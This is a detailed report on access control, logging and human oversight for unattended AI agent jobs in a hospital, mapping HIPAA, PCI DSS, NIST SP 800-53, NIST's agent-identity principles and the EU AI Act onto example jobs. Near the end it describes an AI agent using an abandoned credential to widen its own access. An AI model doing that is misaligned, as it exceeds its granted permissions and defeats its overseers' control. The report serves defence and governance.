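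People who must approve every action may stop reading the requests. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* describes developers who chose "Yes, and don't ask again" when Claude Code asked to run a command. Claude Code saved each approved command to a settings file, including any password in it. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in copies of these files that people had published on GitHub. Cybernews suggests that frequent interruptions make developers less careful. That is plausible, but Apiiro did not measure how closely anybody read the requests.

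Some organisations may be giving up on prior approval. In ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, an executive at JumpCloud, which sells tools for managing access, cites the company's survey of 800 IT leaders in Britain and the United States. A quarter of organisations required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier. The column doesn't explain the fall. Some organisations may have replaced the reviews with better limits, and others may have got tired of them.

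For a given action, the hospital can compare the harm of waiting until morning with the harm of a mistake. A reminder about a cardiology appointment in six weeks can wait six hours without harm, so there is never a good reason for the reminder job to wake anybody. It can file drafts within its limits, list everything else, and leave the nurse to decide what to send. Reviewing 25 drafts is a reasonable amount of work, and she is more likely to read them properly than if the job prompted her for each of its several hundred requests.

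A job that checks overnight blood tests can't always wait until morning for approval. If a patient's potassium is dangerously high at 02:00, waiting until 08:00 could kill them. The hospital could authorise the job in advance to take one action, paging the on-call doctor with the result, and leave any change of treatment to the doctor. The job also needs a carefully chosen limit on how many pages it sends, and a second person to alert when it reaches that limit, because a doctor who gets forty false alarms in a night will soon stop reading them.

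## What rules in health care, payments and AI law require

The hospital has good practical reasons for most of the controls described so far, and some are also required. US hospitals are legally bound by the HIPAA Security Rule. The EU's AI Act is also law, but its strictest requirements apply only to certain AI systems. PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, binds a hospital through its contract with the bank that handles its card payments. NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, is compulsory for US federal agencies and voluntary for most other organisations. NIST's newer guidance on AI agents is voluntary for everyone.

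HIPAA, PCI DSS and SP 800-53 cover accounts and systems in general and have no specific rules for a language model that starts on a timer, so applying them to the reminder job takes some interpretation.

### HIPAA and the reminder job

Suppose the hospital is in Ohio. The Security Rule protects electronic health information that identifies patients, including all 140 discharge summaries. eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, the US government's online text of section 164.312, requires a hospital to limit access to "those persons or software programs that have been granted access rights". The hospital must therefore grant the reminder job access rights before it reads any of the summaries.

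The rule is less clear about whether the job needs its own identity. It requires a unique name or number "for identifying and tracking user identity", and section 164.304 defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access. The rule doesn't specify whether a program counts as an entity. If it does, the reminder job needs its own identifier. Otherwise, the hospital might argue that the analyst is the user and the job can run under her name. But the log would then attribute the job's actions to her, which hardly counts as tracking user identity. A service identity is the safer choice under either reading, though this is an inference rather than a stated requirement.

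Section 164.312 also requires the hospital to verify that whoever seeks access is who they claim to be. A signed assertion of the kind SMART Backend Services uses should meet this requirement. Another provision, on ending inactive sessions, suits a nurse who walks away from a screen better than a job that never pauses. For the job, a short token lifetime gives similar protection.

That provision is "addressable", which means the hospital must adopt the measure if it is reasonable and appropriate. If it isn't, the hospital must document why and adopt an equivalent if that would be reasonable. A table in the rule's appendix, which CustomsMobile reproduces, marks unique identification, audit controls and authentication as required.

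#### How narrow the access must be

Section 164.312 relies on section 164.308 for the rules on granting access. According to the government's explanation of the final rule, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Security Regulations*, an earlier proposal would have required access controls based on context, role or user. The final access-control standard dropped that requirement and kept unique identification and emergency access as its required measures. A hospital can therefore choose how to limit the job, and section 164.312 does not require it to derive permissions from a list of tools.

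Section 164.308(a)(4) requires policies for authorising access that are consistent with HIPAA's Privacy Rule. Under two of its addressable measures, the hospital should have a procedure for granting access, including access through a program or process, and should document, review and modify each user's access rights. The approval in the reminder job's configuration record would be good evidence of both.

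The HIPAA Privacy Rule comes closest to restricting what a job may access. It generally requires a hospital to limit its use of patient information to the minimum necessary for the purpose. It relaxes this requirement when a hospital discloses records to another provider for treatment, but not when the hospital uses them internally. Letting a job read yesterday's summaries to find missing appointments seems easy to justify, but giving it a credential that opens every document in the hospital does not. The rule doesn't specify where to enforce the limit, so the argument for enforcing it outside the model is based on security.

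#### People, logs and the model's provider

HIPAA requires the hospital to name a security official responsible for its security policies as a whole, but it doesn't require an owner for each job. The head of outpatient nursing could leave without the hospital breaking the rule, provided it removed her own access.

The rule is more relevant to the analyst's departure. One addressable measure in section 164.308 is a procedure for ending a person's access when their employment ends. A hospital that adopts it couldn't keep her account open just to keep the reminders running.

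The hospital must also "record and examine" activity in systems that contain health information, and section 164.308 separately requires regular reviews. Neither requirement specifies how often to review the logs or what each entry must contain. An entry with the job's name, the patient and the time could satisfy an auditor even if it omits the run number or prompt version that would explain a wrong reminder. HIPAA sets a six-year retention period for the documentation it requires, but doesn't list ordinary access logs as part of it.

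The most immediate legal question for the reminder job may be whether an outside company runs the model. If so, the program sends that company 140 summaries a night, and the company would normally be what HIPAA calls a business associate. The hospital then needs a contract with it that covers protecting the data, however well the job's service identity is designed.

#### The proposed revision

In January 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed a major revision of the Security Rule that would make nearly all the addressable measures compulsory. It would also require a unique identifier for each user and each "technology asset", a term it defines to include software. That would largely settle whether the reminder job needs its own identity, although jobs that run on the same software might not each need a separate identifier.

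As of 9 July 2026, the proposed revision had not changed section 164.312. The eCFR still listed automatic logoff and encryption as addressable and showed the section as last amended in 2013. The hospital should plan for the proposal but not describe it to its board as current law.

### PCI DSS and a job that reads card payments

PCI DSS has little relevance to the reminder job because the job never handles card data. Suppose the hospital's billing office also runs an AI job at 03:00 that investigates failed card payments and drafts notes for staff. This second job has access to card numbers.

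The PCI Security Standards Council publishes the PCI Data Security Standard, and card companies and banks enforce it through contracts. Some laws also refer to it. Nevada, for example, requires businesses that accept cards to comply. Version 4.0.1, from June 2024, is more explicit than HIPAA about "application and system accounts", commonly called service accounts. The requirements below became compulsory for assessments on 31 March 2025.

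Requirement 7.2.5 limits an account to the privileges the system or application needs to operate, and allows only the systems, applications or processes that specifically need the account to use it. The first rule is in effect a permission ceiling. The second makes it hard to justify reusing the billing job's account for a job that sends receipts, even if the receipts job needs no additional access. The standard doesn't explicitly require one account per job, so this is an inference, but an assessor could reasonably ask why the two jobs share an account.

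Requirement 7.2.5.1 adds periodic reviews of service accounts. Each review must check that the account's access still suits its function, and the organisation must correct any access that doesn't. Management must also acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. The organisation sets the interval between these reviews through a documented risk analysis, whereas the standard requires reviews of people's accounts at least every six months.

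This flexibility makes sense for a payment program whose code changes twice a year. But if the hospital reviews the billing job's account each January and the analyst widens the job's task in February, eleven months could pass before anyone reconsiders its access. The hospital should also review the account every time the job is revised. The reconfirmation features in identity products can send reminders for the scheduled reviews, but they may not detect a new prompt.

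#### When a person uses the job's account

Requirement 8.6 deals with interactive login, in which a person signs in directly to an account meant for software. The analyst might do this with the billing job's account to find out why a run failed. Under requirement 8.6.1, the hospital must prevent such use except in exceptional circumstances. When it makes an exception:

- The hospital must document a business reason, and management must explicitly approve the use.
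- The use must last only as long as the circumstance requires.
- The hospital must confirm who the person is before giving them access.
- Every action must be attributable to that person.

The last condition addresses log entries that record a person's actions under a job's name. It also makes routine testing with the live account a bad idea, since testing a prompt is hardly exceptional. The analyst should have a test account and invented card numbers.

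Requirement 8.6.2 forbids putting a service account's password in scripts, configuration files or the organisation's own code if a person could use the account to log in. Requirement 8.6.3 says the organisation must change the passwords of all service accounts periodically and whenever it suspects a compromise, and must make them more complex if it changes them less often.

These two requirements refer to passwords and passphrases. A job that proves its identity with a private key or through its cloud platform may have neither, in which case the requirements would mostly not apply. The hospital should still keep any private key out of scripts and prompts.

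Under PCI DSS Requirement 6.5.1, each change to a live system needs a description, a record of its security impact and documented approval. Treating a new prompt as such a change would be sensible, but the standard doesn't mention prompts or require the name of the person who wrote one. It also doesn't require a named owner for each service account. The closest requirement is management's acknowledgement, but a senior manager could sign one form covering fifty accounts.

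### SP 800-53 and US federal systems

A federal hospital, such as one run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, would also have to apply SP 800-53 to the reminder job. The catalogue groups its controls into low, moderate and high baselines, according to how much harm a security failure could do. Agencies then adapt the baseline to the system and fill in details that many controls leave blank, such as how often to review accounts.

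AC-2, the account-management control, applies at all three levels. The agency must define which types of account it allows, and AC-2 lists service accounts as one type. The agency must also assign account managers, require approval for new accounts, specify each account's access, monitor its use and review it at an interval the agency sets. It must tell the account managers when a person leaves or an account is no longer needed.

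AC-2 makes an account manager responsible for the reminder job's account. That manager could be the IT administrator who replaces the job's keys and has no opinion on whether the reminders help patients. The job also needs an owner who can judge whether they do, but AC-2 leaves the job's purpose to the agency's other policies.

An addition to AC-2 for moderate and high systems requires the agency to disable an account within a set time if it has expired, has been inactive for too long or is "no longer associated with a user or individual". The last condition could cover an orphaned job that signs in every night, which an inactivity check would miss. But whether it does depends on how the agency records the association. If the directory links the job only to a department, the account may stay active after the head of nursing leaves.

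AC-6, the least-privilege control, applies at moderate and high levels. Its main sentence limits the access of users "or processes acting on behalf of users" to what their tasks require. The accompanying discussion extends the principle to system processes, so that they run with no more privilege than the organisation's work requires. This largely covers a job that acts for no user, which the main sentence alone might seem to leave out.

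The catalogue also contains IA-9, which requires services and applications to identify themselves uniquely and prove their identity before they communicate. Of all the requirements in these texts, it most clearly calls for a job to have its own identity, but none of the three baselines includes it, so an agency has to choose to add it.

CM-3 requires agencies to review, approve and document configuration changes to moderate- and high-impact systems. An agency that counts the job's prompt as part of the configuration would have a record of who approved version 12. If it counts only code and server settings, the analyst could rewrite the prompt without the change appearing in that record.

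### NIST's project on AI agents

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is working out how existing identity standards should apply to agents. Its latest major publication, a blog post of 27 October 2026 titled *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), sets out ten principles. These are guidance, so hospitals and federal agencies can depart from them without breaking a rule.

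Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the principles. Each agent should have an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for, and be traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An organisation should keep an agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to attempt, and should keep a record of its actions that the agent can't alter. People should become involved when the stakes are higher.

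Most of this fits the reminder job well, but "whoever launched it" is hard to apply because a timer launches the job. The configuration record lists the people responsible for the job, which seems to meet the principle's purpose, though not its most natural reading.

The project allows for agents without a user but has given them little direct attention. In their February concept paper, Booth and colleagues included agents that take "autonomous action in response to an input" and proposed studying automated systems that develop and install software. Those systems often run with nobody present, but Booth and colleagues never describe a scheduled run without a user, and their section on delegation is about linking agents to specific people.

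NIST's August post, *Back to the Future*, argues that an agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to "the user or system operating the agent". The term "system" could include a scheduler. NIST also warns that shared credentials make it hard to establish who did what, which it says is particularly serious when health information is shared.

In the post, NIST is cautious about human approval and compares frequent approval requests to an attack in which a thief sends so many sign-in prompts to someone's phone that the person eventually accepts one. It mentions approved "flight plans" for an agent's actions as one way to reduce the number of requests. Such plans would also suit a job that runs at 02:00, although NIST doesn't make that connection.

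Its warning about permissions also applies to an unattended job. An agent with tightly limited permissions might still find an abandoned credential and use it to gain more access. The hospital should therefore check what else is on the machine that runs the job, such as an old configuration file containing an administrator's key.

The principles may change as the project develops. Biometric Update reports that NIST acknowledges today's standards and products don't fully meet all ten. NIST plans laboratory demonstrations and a practice guide with example designs. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, told a conference that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when the centre begins this kind of project, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. The centre received about 650 responses to its concept paper. More respondents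 favoured extending existing standards to cover agents than creating new ones.

### The EU AI Act's duties on logs and oversight

If the hospital were in Lyon, the EU's AI Act would apply alongside data-protection law. The Act's duties on logs and human oversight cover "high-risk" systems, which fall into two main groups. The first is systems with uses listed in Annex III, such as triaging emergency patients or helping public authorities decide who is eligible for health care. The second is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

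The reminder job is probably not high-risk, because it looks for missing appointments and drafts notes for a nurse but doesn't decide who receives treatment. That could change if a manager asked it to rank patients by medical urgency, because software with a medical purpose may count as a medical device. The overnight blood-test job, which pages a doctor about dangerous potassium levels, is more likely to be high-risk. Separate rules for devices that a hospital makes for its own use might still keep it out of the high-risk group, so the hospital would need legal advice.

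#### Articles 12 and 26

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The Act doesn't list the fields a log must contain for most systems, but it does for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must identify the people who checked the results.

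The log would have to make the blood-test job's operation traceable, but Article 12 doesn't explicitly require the log to include a service identity or the name of whoever wrote the prompt. The hospital could reasonably infer that it should log the prompt version, since a changed prompt might be a substantial change to the system.

The provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, must build this logging. Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A hospital that builds a high-risk job and runs it under its own name can be both. As the deployer, it must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

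Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This comes closer than any of the other rules to requiring a named owner. A department's shared mailbox wouldn't meet the requirement, and neither would a manager who has no power to stop the job. But the Act doesn't require one person to be responsible for everything, so the hospital could divide oversight between a doctor and a technician.

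The Act is less clear about whether these people have to be awake when the job runs. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". If that means the months in which the hospital uses the job, a morning review and a working stop button might be enough for a low-stakes task. If it means each run, somebody may have to be on call at 02:00. The Act also ties oversight to the system's risks and autonomy, which suggests, again by inference, that the blood-test job needs a person on call and that a slower, more reversible job might not.

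*AI Identity* criticises the Act for not assigning responsibility when an agent exceeds its delegated authority. This is a fair criticism on liability, but Article 26 does at least require a deployer to assign oversight to someone specific.

#### The new dates

These high-risk duties are not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties for the uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. If the blood-test job is high-risk because it is a medical device, the later date applies to it. The duties in HIPAA and PCI DSS already apply.

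### The rules side by side

In this table, "inferred" marks a reading of the rule that its text doesn't state. The AI Act row covers only high-risk systems.

| Rule | Own identity | Recorded configurer | Named owner | Permission ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule (law) | Yes (inferred) | No | No; one security official for the hospital | Access only as granted; narrow limits outside the model (inferred) |
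| PCI DSS 4.0.1 (contract) | One account per job (inferred) | Approval of prompt changes (inferred) | No; management acknowledges access | Yes |
| SP 800-53 (binding on federal agencies) | Only if the agency chooses IA-9 | Approval of prompt changes at moderate and high (inferred) | Account manager only | Yes, at moderate and high |
| NIST's ten principles (guidance) | Yes | Through tracing to whoever launched the agent (inferred) | Not specified | Yes |
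| EU AI Act (law, from 2027 and 2028) | No | Prompt version in logs (inferred) | People assigned to oversight | No |

The entries for the configurer are the weakest. Most of these rules control who can use an account or change a system, and none mentions prompts. A hospital could pass an audit of its accounts, privileges and logs and still be unable to find out who added a sentence to the prompt.
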